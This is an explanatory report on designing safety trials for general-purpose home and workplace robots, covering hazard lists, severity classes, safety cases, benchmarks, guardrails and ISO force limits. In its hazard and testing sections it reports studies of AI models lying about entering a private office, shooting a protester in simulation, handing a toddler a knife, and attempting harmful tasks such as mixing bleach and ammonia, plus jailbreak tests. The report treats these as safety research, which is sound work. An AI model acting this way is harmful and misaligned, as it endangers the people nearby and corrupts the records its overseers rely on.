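# Designing field trials for general-purpose household and workplace robots

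## What a field trial of a general-purpose robot is, and how robots are being tried now

A general-purpose robot takes instructions in ordinary language and attempts many tasks in places that nobody programmed it for. A field trial is the planned operation of such a robot among people in real homes or workplaces to learn whether it is safe and useful. During 2025 and 2026, several companies moved humanoid robots (machines with two arms and, usually, two legs) from their laboratories into apartments, warehouses and car plants. No dedicated licence exists for such a move.

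Most robots already at work are an older type. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, cites an industry count of five million industrial robots in the world's factories in 2025. A typical one repeats a fixed movement behind a fence that keeps people away. An engineer can list in advance everything it will do, but nobody can do that for a robot that will try whatever a household asks of it.

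### From pictures and words to movement

The difference lies in the software. A robot foundation model is a large neural network, trained on broad data, that turns camera images and instructions into plans or movements. The network is a long series of calculations with a vast number of adjustable values. Each training example contains some video, a request such as "put the cup in the sink", and a record of the movements that carried it out. During training, a program feeds these examples to the network and adjusts the values slightly until the network's output comes close to the recorded movements.

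Figure's *Helix* describes how the company, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, controls them with two neural networks. The slow network condenses the scene and the person's request into a list of numbers. The fast one combines that list with the current camera images and issues movement commands 200 times a second. As the robot moves, the images change and the cycle repeats. If a towel slips, the fast network can correct the grip before the slow one has finished processing the previous image.

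An inspector could not find a line of code in this loop that keeps boiling water away from children. Engineers can put limits around the network, such as a top speed or a room the robot may not enter. But how the network responds to an unfamiliar kettle depends on numerical values that nobody can read as rules, so the practical way to find out is to test it with that kettle.

Teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot's movements from a distance, gets chores done that the network cannot yet do, and it can also supply training material. The operator watches the camera feed and steers, often while software keeps the robot upright. According to The Robot Report, a teleoperator guides NEO, a home robot from the company 1X, through an unfamiliar chore, and the robot learns from it. A folded shirt looks the same whether the network or an employee folded it, so nobody can judge the robot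 by the finished chore, and a trial has to log who was in control, minute by minute.

### Why a laboratory is not enough

Every home has different objects in different places, and Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) describes coping with that variety as a bigger challenge for robotics than any feat of agility. Figure's *Introducing Index* describes a collection of videos in which people film themselves doing chores and jobs. Each 1,000 hours of video contains 373 different tasks, 1,146 different objects and 116 different places, which makes about 50 million possible combinations. Most make no sense, but if one in a thousand does, 50,000 remain. At ten minutes each, one robot working day and night would need more than eleven months to try them all once. This estimate leaves out differences in the lighting, the wording of the request, where the dog is lying and who walks in. It also allows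 only one attempt per combination, though a robot that succeeds at a task once may fail at it later the same day.

Broad training data is meant to make a robot's performance in some kitchens predict its performance in others, so a developer could argue that exhaustive testing is unnecessary. This is a fair argument about average performance, and a well-chosen sample of rooms can test it. But injuries tend to come from rare combinations of circumstances, which such a sample can miss. A trial large enough to measure how often a robot gets towels into the basket may include no toddler who grabs its leg, and a laboratory could not ethically stage that with a real child.

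### Trials, demonstrations, pilots and launches

A company that demonstrates a robot chooses the room, the task and usually which recording to show. *US's Figure AI humanoid robot completes longest fully autonomous task* (Ngo, 2026) describes a typical demonstration, in which a Figure robot unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in one kitchen, completing 61 separate actions in four minutes without human help. This shows that the task is possible but not how often the robot fails, because nobody outside the company knows how many attempts came before.

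In a paid pilot, a customer pays to find out whether the robot is worth the money, and the resulting figures mostly measure output. In a product launch, the robot goes to whoever buys it, and the seller learns about problems through complaints and returns.

A field trial starts from a question about safety and usefulness, and its designers decide how to answer it before the first robot arrives. They define an operating domain, which is the set of tasks, rooms, objects, people and conditions in which the robot may act during a given stage. They also write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for that use in that place. They measure exposure in robot-hours, where one robot-hour is one hour of one robot operating near people. They give every harmful event a severity class, from a near miss (no injury, but one could have happened under slightly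 different conditions) to death. They set stopping rules, which are conditions that pause or end part or all of the trial, and they show the safety data to a monitoring board independent of the developer. They also track whether the people at risk are participants, who have agreed to take part, or bystanders, such as guests, children, cleaners or co-workers, who encounter the robot without having enrolled.

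Measured against that description, most of what companies now call trials are something else, or several things at once.

### Robots in homes

The largest announced household trial is by GigaAI, a company in Wuhan, China, which unveiled its SeeLight S1 robot on May 20, 2026. *China's first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials* (Shen and Du, 2026) reports that the first 100 robots "have entered household testing", but the chores it describes took place in a model apartment of about 150 square metres. After less than a month of training on that site, one robot served a breakfast of bread and microwaved chicken in under eight minutes while another took clothes from a dryer and folded them. eWeek's *China's GigaAI Sends 100 Humanoid Robots Into Homes for Real-World Chore Trial* (2026) also refers to homes in its headline but to "model homes" in its text. The company planned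 to open the programme to real households, including homes with children and elderly residents, in the third quarter. As of June, the figure of 100 is therefore the number of robots under test and cannot be taken as the number of participating families.

The two reports give more detail about the robots' clumsiness than about their danger. Tidying four books could take more than five minutes, folding one garment could take more than ten, and the robot sometimes spilled water when it reached for a mug. Neither report gives the number of injuries, near misses or hours run, or describes who supervises the robots and how. A spill that is a nuisance in a model apartment is a fall hazard in a home with an 80-year-old, and trial staff would log it as a near miss.

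Figure's test of September 2026 is much better documented. Adcock (2026), Figure's chief executive, said that the company rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and ran its robots there without any new training. The robots had three jobs: put 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket, fold four towels and put them in a basket, and make a bed. PyTorchKR's *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026), a detailed account on a Korean developers' forum, reproduces the counts:

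| Task | Whole task completed, with human-behaviour data | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Folding towels | 87 of 140 runs (62%) | 12 of 140 (9%) |
| Tidying toys | 56 of 140 (40%) | 7 of 140 (5%) |
| Making a bed | 94 of 140 (67%) | 16 of 140 (11%) |
| All three | 237 of 420 (56%) | 35 of 420 (8%; Figure's text gives 9%) |

Figure controlled the comparison carefully, giving both versions the same architecture, task-specific training and test conditions. Only one had first trained on Index. Figure gave no partial credit and kept the test homes and objects out of the training data. However, it tuned a separate version of the model for each job, so the result covers only three trained skills in unfamiliar homes, which is much less than a robot doing whatever its owner asks.

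The test provides little evidence about safety. When a person had to step in for safety, Figure ended the run and scored it as a failure. That is a sound rule for measuring skill, but the 183 failed runs therefore mix safety interventions with ordinary failures, such as towels that missed the basket, and the success counts do not separate them. The total running time was also small. Figure allowed one minute per toy, three per towel and four for the bed, so even if every run had used its full time, the 420 runs of the better model would have totaled about 72 hours. Koetsier (2026), in *Figure’s Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump*, wonders whether the company can reach 95% within months. Even if it does, a robot that finishes 95% of its chores might still hurt somebody, whether or not it completes the chore.

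1X is selling its robot rather than testing it, at least on paper. Jang, Sleeper and Børnich (2025), in *NEO Home Robot*, launched NEO in October 2025 as "consumer-ready" and as the safest humanoid on earth. A claim like that would need injury rates per hour of use for NEO and its rivals, and NEO was not yet in customers' hands. The price is $20,000 for early access or $499 a month, with a refundable deposit of $200. 1X's *NEO* promises "basic autonomy" at first, with a company expert supervising remotely, at scheduled times, the complex tasks that the robot does not know. (Privacy terms, such as rooms the robot may not enter, come with that arrangement.)

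It is less clear whether deliveries have begun. In early October 2026 Salvador found that 1X was still taking deposits on its order page and promising to start US deliveries in 2026, and reported no robot in a customer's home. According to ohsem.me, which carries what looks like a company press release, the first robots off the production line were going to 1X's laboratory and to "Internal Home Testing". That internal programme may well be the nearest thing 1X has to a field trial, and its results would interest buyers, but Salvador's survey mentions no results from it. Customers who take early delivery will in effect be testing the robot under a purchase contract rather than a trial protocol.

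Two start-ups in San Francisco sell visits by robots rather than the robots themselves. One of them, Tau Robotics, charges $30 an hour for vacuuming, emptying the trash, picking up clutter and wiping up spills. KTVU's *Robot house cleaning service is being offered in this Bay Area city* reports that customers need an invitation, that a session lasts at most an hour, and that the company has eight humanoids, most of which it uses for development. Accounts differ on who controls the robots, which is the most important question for a trial. Tau's chief executive, Alex Koch, told KTVU that an operator and the AI control each robot jointly. PYMNTS's *$30 an Hour Buys a Robot Housekeeper in San Francisco* reports that one trained operator drives each robot in real time for the whole visit, and that AI helps only with balance and motor control. If the second account is right, a perfect safety record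 at Tau would mostly be evidence about its operators.

Tau has disclosed that the operators supervising its robots are background-checked employees who work from its own premises. humanoid.guide's *Tau Robotics offers humanoid cleaning service in San Francisco* lists what the company has not disclosed, including how long jobs take, which tasks it refuses and how often operators intervene. It also quotes Ken Goldberg, a robotics researcher at Berkeley, who thinks the service is "too early" and doubts that the robots can do anything close to useful cleaning.

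The rival service, Gatsby, charges $150 a visit and says it uses no live operator. geekspin's *The Jetsons future is here, robots will clean your home for $150* reports that the robot worked alone in an apartment for about three hours on its first paid job. If "alone" means that the customer was out, those hours provide little evidence about safety around people and would not count as robot-hours.

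### Robots at work

Workplace trials have run longer, in more controlled conditions. BMW's pilot at its Spartanburg plant in South Carolina, which Salvador describes, lasted ten months in 2025. A Figure robot lifted more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts into position for welding over about 1,250 operating hours. BMW also disclosed that it had added safety barriers and partitions. That was sensible, but hours spent behind a barrier show only that the robot can do the job and keep running, and very little about what happens when somebody reaches into its workspace.

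A high success rate would not settle that question either. Suppose a humanoid packed car parts on a production line and succeeded 98 times in 100. That rate would not be comparable to Figure's 56%, because a production line has known parts in known places, while Figure's robots were working in homes that were new to them. The rate also would not show how the robot failed the other two times. Leaving a part in the wrong slot and dropping one on someone's foot would both count as failures, but only the dropped part belongs in a safety report.

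Agility Robotics, the American maker of a warehouse humanoid called Digit, has the longest commercial record in the field, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026). That record is still short. Agility's stock-market filing lists nine committed facilities, three robots at its main customer and $174,362 of revenue for the first half of 2026, and Nexithon Technologies counts one customer-confirmed deployment. A single related party has ordered 1,000 robots for $300 million, to be shipped in 2027. These figures are meant for investors and don't include the hours that robots have spent within reach of workers, or the injuries and near misses in those hours. This gap will soon matter more. Koetsier's site headlined the launch of the newest model, Digit 5, "No More Safety Cages", and once the cages go, every hour of operation near staff becomes a robot-hour.

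### An invented trial of 100 homes

No published trial yet supplies enough detail to work through the design of one, so an invented case has to do. A developer places one walking robot, weighing 30 kg, in each of 100 homes. Each robot operates near people for 20 hours a week, and the trial lasts 26 weeks:

100 homes × 20 hours × 26 weeks = 52,000 robot-hours.

The machine is close to one that people can already order, NEO. Mchunu (2026), in *1X NEO Review (2026)*, cites the manufacturer's figures: NEO weighs about 30 kg, walks at 1.4 metres a second and runs for roughly four hours on a battery charge. One charge would cover a day's use, since twenty hours a week is a little under three hours a day.

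Each home contributes 520 robot-hours over the trial, and the whole fleet runs for 2,000 hours a week. At that rate, the trial would pass the total running time of BMW's ten-month pilot in less than a week. A real trial would fall short of the 52,000-hour total, which assumes that all 100 robots start on the same day, none breaks down, and no household goes on holiday or drops out.

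## Listing the hazards and setting the tests a robot must pass before entry

Before any of the 100 robots in the invented trial enters a home, its developer must write down the ways it could hurt someone. The robot has too many possible chores to list, so the developer needs a starting point other than chores.

A developer can list hazards by starting from the ways people get hurt. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) lists falls, poisoning, burns, choking and drowning as the leading causes of preventable death in American homes. Cuts and crushed fingers seldom kill, but a robot could easily cause them, so they bring the list to seven injuries. For each injury in each room, the developer can work backwards to what the robot would have to do, or fail to do, for it to happen there. Hospital records help with the details. Jindal and colleagues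 drew on a US system that collects about 500,000 emergency-room reports a year, including one about a three-year-old found with a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. These records describe accidents that happened without robots, so the developer must add hazards specific to the machine, such as the battery running out when the robot is halfway down the stairs.

### Four kinds of cause

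The same injury can have different causes. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) sorts the causes into contextual hazards, misalignment and adversarial actors, and divides contextual hazards into physical and semantic ones. With seven injuries, six rooms and four kinds of cause, the developer has 168 combinations to consider, though many, such as those that pair drowning with a hallway, will not apply.

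Physical hazards depend on where bodies and objects are and how they move. The 30 kg robot could lose its balance on the stairs at home and land on a child, or its arm could pin a packer's hand against a shelf at work. These are the hazards engineers understand best. They have mathematical methods, developed over decades, for keeping a machine out of a defined set of unsafe positions, as well as limits on contact force.

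Semantic hazards depend on what things are and what people do with them. A robot that gently hands an uncut blueberry to a one-year-old creates a choking hazard, even if it moves perfectly. Switching off an office building's electricity is safe during scheduled maintenance but dangerous at other times. Sinha and colleagues note that semantic mistakes also tend to cause harm later than physical ones. A blanket left on a space heater may catch fire after the robot has gone back to its charger, so staff who watch only for collisions will miss the hazard.

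A robot is misaligned when it does something the people around it would not want, even though whoever gave the instruction meant no harm. Sinha and colleagues give the household example of a robot that sweeps the trash under the rug. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) put models from the AI company Anthropic in control of a simulated robot. In 62 of 100 runs, one of them, Claude Fable 5.1, denied entering a private office although it knew or suspected that it had. Neither act injures anyone, but both would make a trial's records inaccurate, so the developer cannot accept a robot's own account of what it did as evidence.

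Misaligned models can also act violently. In *We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun*, Kezin, hronir and Chua (2026) gave models a simulated delivery robot with several tools, including a gun. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 shot a protester who was blocking a warehouse entrance in 21 of 30 runs, then carried on with the delivery. Three other models never shot anyone. Household robots will work near kitchen knives, so the hazard list should include every tool within the robot's reach. Because behavior varied between models, the developer has to test the exact model that will run in the homes.

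Adversarial actors are people who misuse the robot or break into it. At home, this may be a teenager testing whether the robot will do something mildly dangerous. At work, an intruder might remove a warning sign from the robot's camera images, so that the robot walks into a hazardous area. *SoK* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 96 papers on the security and privacy of such robots. It found weaknesses in the models, in the robots' own software and in outside services such as cloud computing, and a weakness in one place can cause harm in another. The hazard list therefore has to cover the developer's suppliers as well as its robot.

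### Severity classes

A developer who has listed a hundred hazards needs to know which ones matter most. Jindal and colleagues grade injuries as none, minor, moderate or severe. A trial needs two more grades, one for near misses and one for death. Without a grade for near misses, a dropped knife that just misses a foot is recorded as "none", the same as an uneventful hour.

| Severity class | Outcome | Robot example |
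|---|---|---|
| 0: near miss | No injury, but one could have happened under slightly different conditions | The robot drops a kitchen knife beside a resident's bare foot |
| 1: minor | An injury that heals with first aid or no treatment | A swinging arm bruises a co-worker |
| 2: moderate | An injury that needs a doctor or nurse, but no hospital stay, and leaves no lasting damage | The robot spills tea and scalds a hand |
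| 3: severe | An injury that needs a hospital stay or causes permanent damage | The robot falls against an 80-year-old and breaks her hip |
| 4: death | Someone dies of the injury | A resident dies after breathing gas from mixed cleaning products |

Staff grade an event by its outcome, not by how hard the robot struck, because the same nudge may give a warehouse worker a bruise and an old man a fracture. For a near miss, staff also record the worst outcome that could plausibly have followed. They log a dropped knife as "class 0, potential class 3", so they can still find it among 200 spilled drinks. Broken plates and breaches of privacy go into a separate log.

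### One entry from start to finish

Sinha and colleagues mention a household that asks a robot to "clean the kitchen" and assumes it will not mix bleach with ammonia. In the invented trial, the full entry could read as follows.

A robot might use two household products, bleach and an ammonia-based glass cleaner, on the same surface, where they react to form chloramine, a toxic gas. This could happen in three ways. The model may fail to connect the two products with the gas, which is a semantic failure. It may make the connection and keep cleaning anyway, which is misalignment. Or someone may ask the robot to make the gas, which is misuse. Each of these needs its own test, because a robot that refuses to make the gas on request may still make it by accident.

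Exposure is a matter of counting. Suppose that 30 of the 100 homes keep both products and that each household asks for a clean kitchen twice a week:

30 homes × 2 cleanings × 26 weeks = 1,560 cleanings with both bottles within reach.

The figure of 30 is a guess that the developer would replace with a count from home visits. Anyone in the kitchen is at risk, and the robot would give no warning. Sinha and colleagues point out that a robot without a sense of smell cannot detect spoiled milk. Such a robot would not detect chloramine either.

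A whiff stings the eyes and throat, but a heavy dose in a closed room can cause fatal lung damage. The developer grades a hazard by its worst credible outcome, so this one is class 4.

The best safeguard is for staff to remove the ammonia cleaner before the trial and give the household a substitute, since this doesn't depend on the robot. The second is a check outside the model that stops the gripper from closing on any bottle except the one the trial supplies, and the third is the model's own training.

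To test this, staff build a mock kitchen and fill real bottles with coloured water. They repeat the instruction many times, moving the bottles, rewording the request and turning some labels to the wall. In some runs they pour the "bleach" into the sink themselves before the robot arrives. The robot fails if both liquids reach the same surface. In a separate series, staff ask the robot outright to mix the two liquids. They also do some runs with the gripper check switched off to see what the model does by itself.

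Some risk remains because a guest may bring a new cleaner or a resident may keep bleach in an unlabelled spray bottle. The entry lists these possibilities, how often staff will inspect the cupboards, and who accepted the remaining risk.

### What a safety case contains

Railways and nuclear plants have used safety cases for decades. A safety case makes one main claim, for example that this robot is safe enough to spend 20 hours a week in these 100 homes doing these chores. It then makes a supporting claim for each hazard, and each of those needs evidence and a reason why the evidence supports it. The document also describes the robot, including the version of its model, and the operating domain. It lists the hazards, the safeguards, the results of every test, including failures, the assumptions, and the remaining risks.

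For the kitchen entry, the claim might be that no robot in the trial will produce a toxic gas. The evidence would be signed inspections of 100 kitchens, tests of the gripper check, and the results from the mock kitchen. The main assumption is that nobody brings in ammonia. A reviewer can challenge that assumption and ask whether it will still hold in week ten, which is hard to do with only test scores. Because the developer writes the safety case and wants it to succeed, someone with no stake in the trial should try to find flaws in it.

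Evidence of safety is difficult to gather because testing a robot for danger among real people is itself dangerous. Sinha and colleagues therefore conclude that the case for a robot's safety must rely on tests done away from people. They also want results broken down by severity, which would stop a developer from averaging one serious failure, such as a toddler getting hold of a knife, with a hundred harmless fumbles.

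### What question-and-answer tests can show

The least expensive way to gather evidence is to question the model without using a robot. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) introduces ASIMOV, a set of such questions built from hospital injury reports and photographs of real rooms. The paper also tests models that were given written rules of conduct. With the best rules, a model's judgments of which actions were undesirable matched people's 84.3% of the time.

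Jindal and colleagues followed it with ASIMOV-2.0, which has 319 written scenarios, 287 short videos and 164 images. Five people labelled each scenario and video, and the researchers dropped cases on which the labellers disagreed. Models scored lower as the questions came closer to what a robot does. In September 2025 the three leading models averaged 92.3% at naming the most likely injury in a written scenario, but the best score for judging whether an action was safe was 74%. In the image test, the researchers told each model the limits of a robot's body, such as the heaviest load it could lift, and asked it to point to suitable objects. Models broke the limits in 38.6% to 75% of cases.

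Those models are now more than a year old, but newer ones show the same gap. Bhamidipaty and colleagues gave the five latest generally available Claude models six everyday situations, first in writing and then through a simulated robot. In writing, the models were nearly always helpful, honest and harmless. When controlling the robot, they often misunderstood their surroundings, and Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the scenes to provoke failures, so the 30% rate does not predict how often this would happen in real homes. But the gap between the written and robot results makes a high score on written questions poor evidence for a safety case. A low score is more useful, because a model that gets the written questions wrong should not go on to further tests.

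### Simulators and deliberate searches for failure

A simulator lets the developer watch the robot act without putting anyone near it. Conventional simulators calculate the physics of each object, which takes a lot of work for cloth, liquids and people. A learned world model is a neural network that predicts the next video frames from the current camera images and the robot's planned movements.

In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) built a simulator at Google DeepMind and compared its predictions with more than 1,600 trials on real two-armed table robots. For one version of the robot's software, they changed the scene in four ways: a new background, a small distracting toy, a large one, or an unfamiliar object to pick up. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86, where 1 is a perfect linear relation.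 The simulator also put the changes in nearly the right order of difficulty. For each condition, the researchers found the largest difference in real success rate from any condition that the simulator had ranked on the wrong side of it. These differences averaged 0.06, or six percentage points. But the predicted success rates were too low throughout, and four kinds of change are not many to base a correlation on.

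The same team also used the simulator to look for unsafe behavior. They added hazards to pictures of ordinary scenes and let the simulated robot act. It touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly, and it closed a laptop on scissors lying on the keyboard when told to close the laptop. When the researchers rebuilt these scenes with real props, the real robot made the same mistakes.

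That is good evidence that the simulator's warnings deserve attention. It does not show how many hazards the simulator would miss, because the researchers started from the failures it had predicted. The network also simulated contact between small objects poorly, sometimes making new ones appear. Each simulated episode lasted only eight seconds, which may be too short for the kitchen entry, where several minutes can pass between the bleach and the ammonia.

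*Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to search for hazards that takes fewer resources and doesn't simulate movement. An image generator edits photographs from the robot's cameras, such as by changing the lighting or adding a person. A program then measures the distance between each edited picture and pictures of familiar scenes, as represented in the robot's own neural network. The predicted success rate is the share of edited pictures that fall within a threshold distance.

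More than 500 real trials in twelve altered conditions tested the method. Its predictions were off by an average of 10 percentage points for one robot controller and 19 for another. It also correctly predicted that changing the height of the table would lower the success rate far more than a person standing close by, which few engineers would have guessed. In the real trials, the new height cut the success rate from about 65% to about 10%, while the person made almost no difference. The developer in the invented trial should therefore measure the height of the kitchen counters.

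An error of 10 or 19 points is tolerable for choosing which conditions to try on a real robot, but far too large for ruling out an accident that must not happen even once in 1,560 cleanings. The method also predicts failed chores rather than injuries.

### Tests on real robots

In September 2026, the company Robocurve ran a test called RoboHarm. According to 爱范儿's *GPT-6 伤人实测曝光* (2026), three models each controlled a real two-armed robot through five dangerous tasks, 20 times per task. One task was to mix bleach and ammonia. Another was to stab the object on the table that was not bread, which was a baby doll. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted the harmful act in 97% of its trials, and 62% of those attempts succeeded. Claude Fable 5.1 refused 20% of the time and completed 34% of the tasks. MolmoAct2, an open model built for robots, never refused but completed only 6%.

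These averages hide differences between tasks. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports 22 explicit refusals in 300 trials, 20 of them from one model refusing one task. Fable's 20% also amounts to 20 refusals, so it must have refused one task every time and never refused the other four. A developer who saw only the average might expect some caution on every task. MolmoAct2's low score reflects clumsiness, and a more skilful version with the same training could do much more harm.

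Stabbing a doll hurts nobody, and a model may well recognise a doll, but that doesn't excuse pushing a screwdriver into a toaster, which was another of the tasks. The more important limit is that RoboHarm covers only misuse. It doesn't test whether the same robots would mix the chemicals after an innocent request to clean the kitchen.

In November 2026, Google DeepMind released ASIMOV-Jailbreak, a test made up of trick requests. Google reported 99.5% resistance for its Gemini 4 Argon model (EconoTimes, *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance*, 2026). That is a strong result, but someone determined to misuse a robot at home can keep trying.

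The final tests before a robot enters a real home should take place in a mock one, which is the best place to test long chores where an early mistake affects later steps. GigaAI's model apartment in Wuhan would work if staff set up hazards there as well as laundry. Adult staff play the residents, weighted dummies stand in for toddlers, and warm water replaces boiling water. Surprises will still be rarer than in a family home, because a dummy grabs the robot's leg only if somebody has planned for it to.

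The developer should fix the pass marks before the tests begin and base them on the severity of each hazard, not on a general success rate. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, calculate that a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time still makes 100 mistakes in a day of 10,000 movements. For hazards in class 1 or 2, the developer can set a maximum rate of unsafe acts. For hazards that could reach class 3 or 4, a reasonable rule is to allow no unsafe act in the whole mock-home series and to require at least one safeguard that still works when the model fails. A series with no unsafe acts does not prove that the true rate is zero, but more runs give stronger evidence that it is low.

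### Guards around the model

A safeguard must be separate from the model to keep working when the model fails. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue for building robots this way in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*. They say safety training improves a model's usual behaviour but doesn't stop a bad decision from reaching the motors. Training data also contains very few catastrophes, so the model has had the least practice in situations where mistakes do the most harm.

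The design monitors what the robot perceives, plans and does, and it can intervene at two gates. A decision gate rejects a dangerous plan and makes the planner produce another. An action gate checks the motor commands against physical limits. Both are necessary, because a collision filter cannot detect that handing over a knife is dangerous in a particular situation, and a language model that can detect this is too slow to prevent a collision. Because the safety checks are separate modules, an inspector can test one without understanding the whole robot.

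Because a general-purpose robot can do almost anything, it can go wrong in almost any way. Sinha and colleagues suggest that its guards may have to be "safety generalists" with an equally broad understanding of danger. The developer would then have to verify a second large neural network, which might fail in the same situations as the first. Suppose that the model starts something dangerous once in 100 cleanings and that the guard misses one dangerous act in ten. If their errors are unrelated, one cleaning in 1,000 goes wrong, or between one and two of the trial's 1,560. If the guard instead misses every dangerous act the model starts, about 16 go wrong.

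Experiments so far suggest such guards help. In *LEASH*, Huang (2026) tested six leading models on 92 simulated tasks and 13 tasks with physical robots, and found generally high rates of harm. Huang then added gates that used a separate decision model to review the task, each action and each irreversible step. Harm fell for all six models, and the robots still completed most of the tasks they had completed before. However, the planner and the gates share one safety policy, so a hazard missing from that policy could get past every gate.

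Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares the company's semantic, physical and operational safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes. Combining them is reassuring only if they have different weaknesses. One safeguard is a model that detects people entering the robot's working area and stops the robot. Google DeepMind warns that this is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system", so a safety case should not treat it as one.

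The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because a guard needs less built-in knowledge when the robot is allowed to do less. A guard for a robot that may use any cleaning product needs some knowledge of chemistry. If the robot may touch only one bottle, the guard just has to recognise that bottle, and a locked cupboard works without recognising anything. Each such restriction removes some of the generality that the trial is supposed to study. For hazards that could kill, that loss is worth accepting in the first homes, and the developer can relax the restrictions one at a time as evidence comes in.

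## Limiting the harm a robot's body can do

An action gate needs numerical limits, such as how fast the robot may move near a person and how hard it may press on one. Factories already have such limits for collaborative robots, which are mostly robot arms that work beside people without a fence. The safety standards for these robots are the best starting point for the invented trial, although they were not written for robots that walk or for homes with toddlers.

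### Three ways to work without a fence

The simplest method is to stop the robot whenever someone comes close. A laser scanner or a light curtain (a row of beams that a person interrupts) can trigger the stop, and Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* explains that either can replace a fence under the current factory standard. A home robot that stopped whenever someone entered the room would be safe, but it would do chores only in empty rooms, so the trial would collect few robot-hours.

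The robot can also keep moving as long as it stays far enough from people. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines the protective separation distance as the shortest permissible distance between a person and any hazardous moving part. The robot has to be able to stop before it reaches the person. If the robot and a resident walk towards each other at 1.4 metres per second each, and the robot takes one second to notice and stop, they could close 2.8 metres, which is the width of many kitchens. A slower robot needs less room, but the resident's speed still adds to the distance needed.

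In the remaining method, power and force limiting, engineers expect contact and keep it gentle. This matters most in a home, where people and robots have to squeeze past each other. It requires defining "gentle" for every part of the human body.

### Where the limits came from

ISO published that definition in 2016 in a technical specification, ISO/TS 15066. Its limits first appeared in work by DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers. DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017) gives the full table, which covers 29 points in 12 body regions. Each region has a limit on force, from 65 newtons (N) for the face to 220 N for the thigh. The chest limit is 140 N, roughly the weight of a 14 kg suitcase. Each point also has a limit on pressure, which is force divided by the contact area, and a robot that exceeds either limit fails.

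These values apply when the robot traps a body part against something. If the person can recoil, the contact is shorter and the limits double, so the chest limit becomes 280 N. The limits for the skull, forehead and face do not double.

The pressure limits are based on the onset of pain, not injury. Researchers at the University of Mainz pressed a small plunger against 100 adult volunteers until the pressure began to hurt. DGUV set each limit at the third quartile of the results, so about three-quarters of the volunteers felt some pain at that pressure. The threshold also differs between people and, for the same person, from one time to another, according to DGUV's *Pain threshold map*.

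The force limits have a weaker basis. DGUV drew them from a review of 180 publications and aimed to keep any injury below the lowest grade on a medical injury scale. Fraunhofer IFF, a German research institute, points out that nobody had verified these limits in experiments on people. It later ran such experiments on more than 100 volunteers, using a pendulum for impacts and a slow press for pinching, and proposed new limits. The 280 N in the calculation below is one of the older, unverified limits.

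In February 2025, ISO published a revision of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots. The revision incorporates the requirements of ISO/TS 15066, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025). It still limits force and pressure but drops the idea of a "collaborative robot". Only an application can now be collaborative, meaning a particular robot with a particular tool doing a particular job. An arm that is harmless with a foam gripper can be dangerous with a screwdriver. The developer of a robot that changes tools and jobs all day therefore has to check every combination in the operating domain.

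### A robot walks into someone

Suppose the trial's 30 kg robot fails to detect a resident and walks into her chest. The model behind the limits treats the robot and the resident as two masses connected by a spring, which represents the give in her chest. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) derive a speed limit from this model step by step in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*.

The robot arrives at speed v while the resident stands still. As the spring compresses, the robot slows down and she starts to move backwards, until both have the same speed. At that moment the spring is at its shortest and the force on her chest is at its peak. Momentum does not change during the collision, so the shared speed is:

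v × m_robot / (m_robot + m_human).

The two bodies moving together have less kinetic energy than the robot had before it hit her. The missing energy is in the spring, and it comes to:

½μv², where 1/μ = 1/m_human + 1/m_robot.

A spring of stiffness k under a force F stores F²/2k. Setting the two energies equal gives the peak force:

F = v√(kμ).

For the chest, k is 25 N per millimetre, or 25,000 N per metre. ISO/TS 15066 gives the chest an effective mass of 40 kg, and the robot's mass is 30 kg:

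μ = (40 × 30) / (40 + 30) = 17.14 kg

√(kμ) = √(25,000 × 17.14) ≈ 655 N for each metre per second

highest speed = 280 / 655 ≈ 0.43 m/s

force at 1.4 m/s = 655 × 1.4 ≈ 920 N.

At its normal walking speed, the robot would exceed the limit by a factor of more than three, but it would not necessarily break her ribs. By the same calculation, an adult who walked into another at 1.4 m/s would cause a force of about 990 N. Yet people who bump into each other in corridors are seldom hurt, because they turn, raise their hands and both have soft bodies. The model is also least reliable at forces this high, because 920 N would push the chest in by 37 mm, and a real chest does not behave like a simple spring over that distance. Although the formula predicts injuries poorly, it is good for setting a cautious speed limit.

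### Checking the inputs

The stiffness and the force limit both come from DGUV's tables. The stiffness is the less certain description of a real person. DGUV (2022) acknowledges that the body's measured stiffness sometimes differs from that of the springs in test instruments. An error in stiffness changes the highest speed less than proportionally, because force grows with the square root of stiffness. If the resident's chest were twice as stiff, the highest speed would fall from 0.43 to 0.30 m/s.

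The 40 kg figure needs more care because it describes how much of the body resists a push, which depends on posture. Zanella and colleagues give the example of a thigh, which weighs about 10 kg but counts as 75 kg because a standing person cannot pull it away. Someone with her back against a kitchen counter cannot recoil at all. In the formula, her mass becomes infinite, μ rises to the robot's full 30 kg, and the highest speed drops to 0.32 m/s. Once the first peak has passed, the limit for trapped body parts also applies, so the robot must not keep pushing with more than 140 N. Zanella and colleagues note that the specification's own formula leaves out trapping. Homes are full of counters, walls and sofas, so the developer should treat trapping as a normal case.

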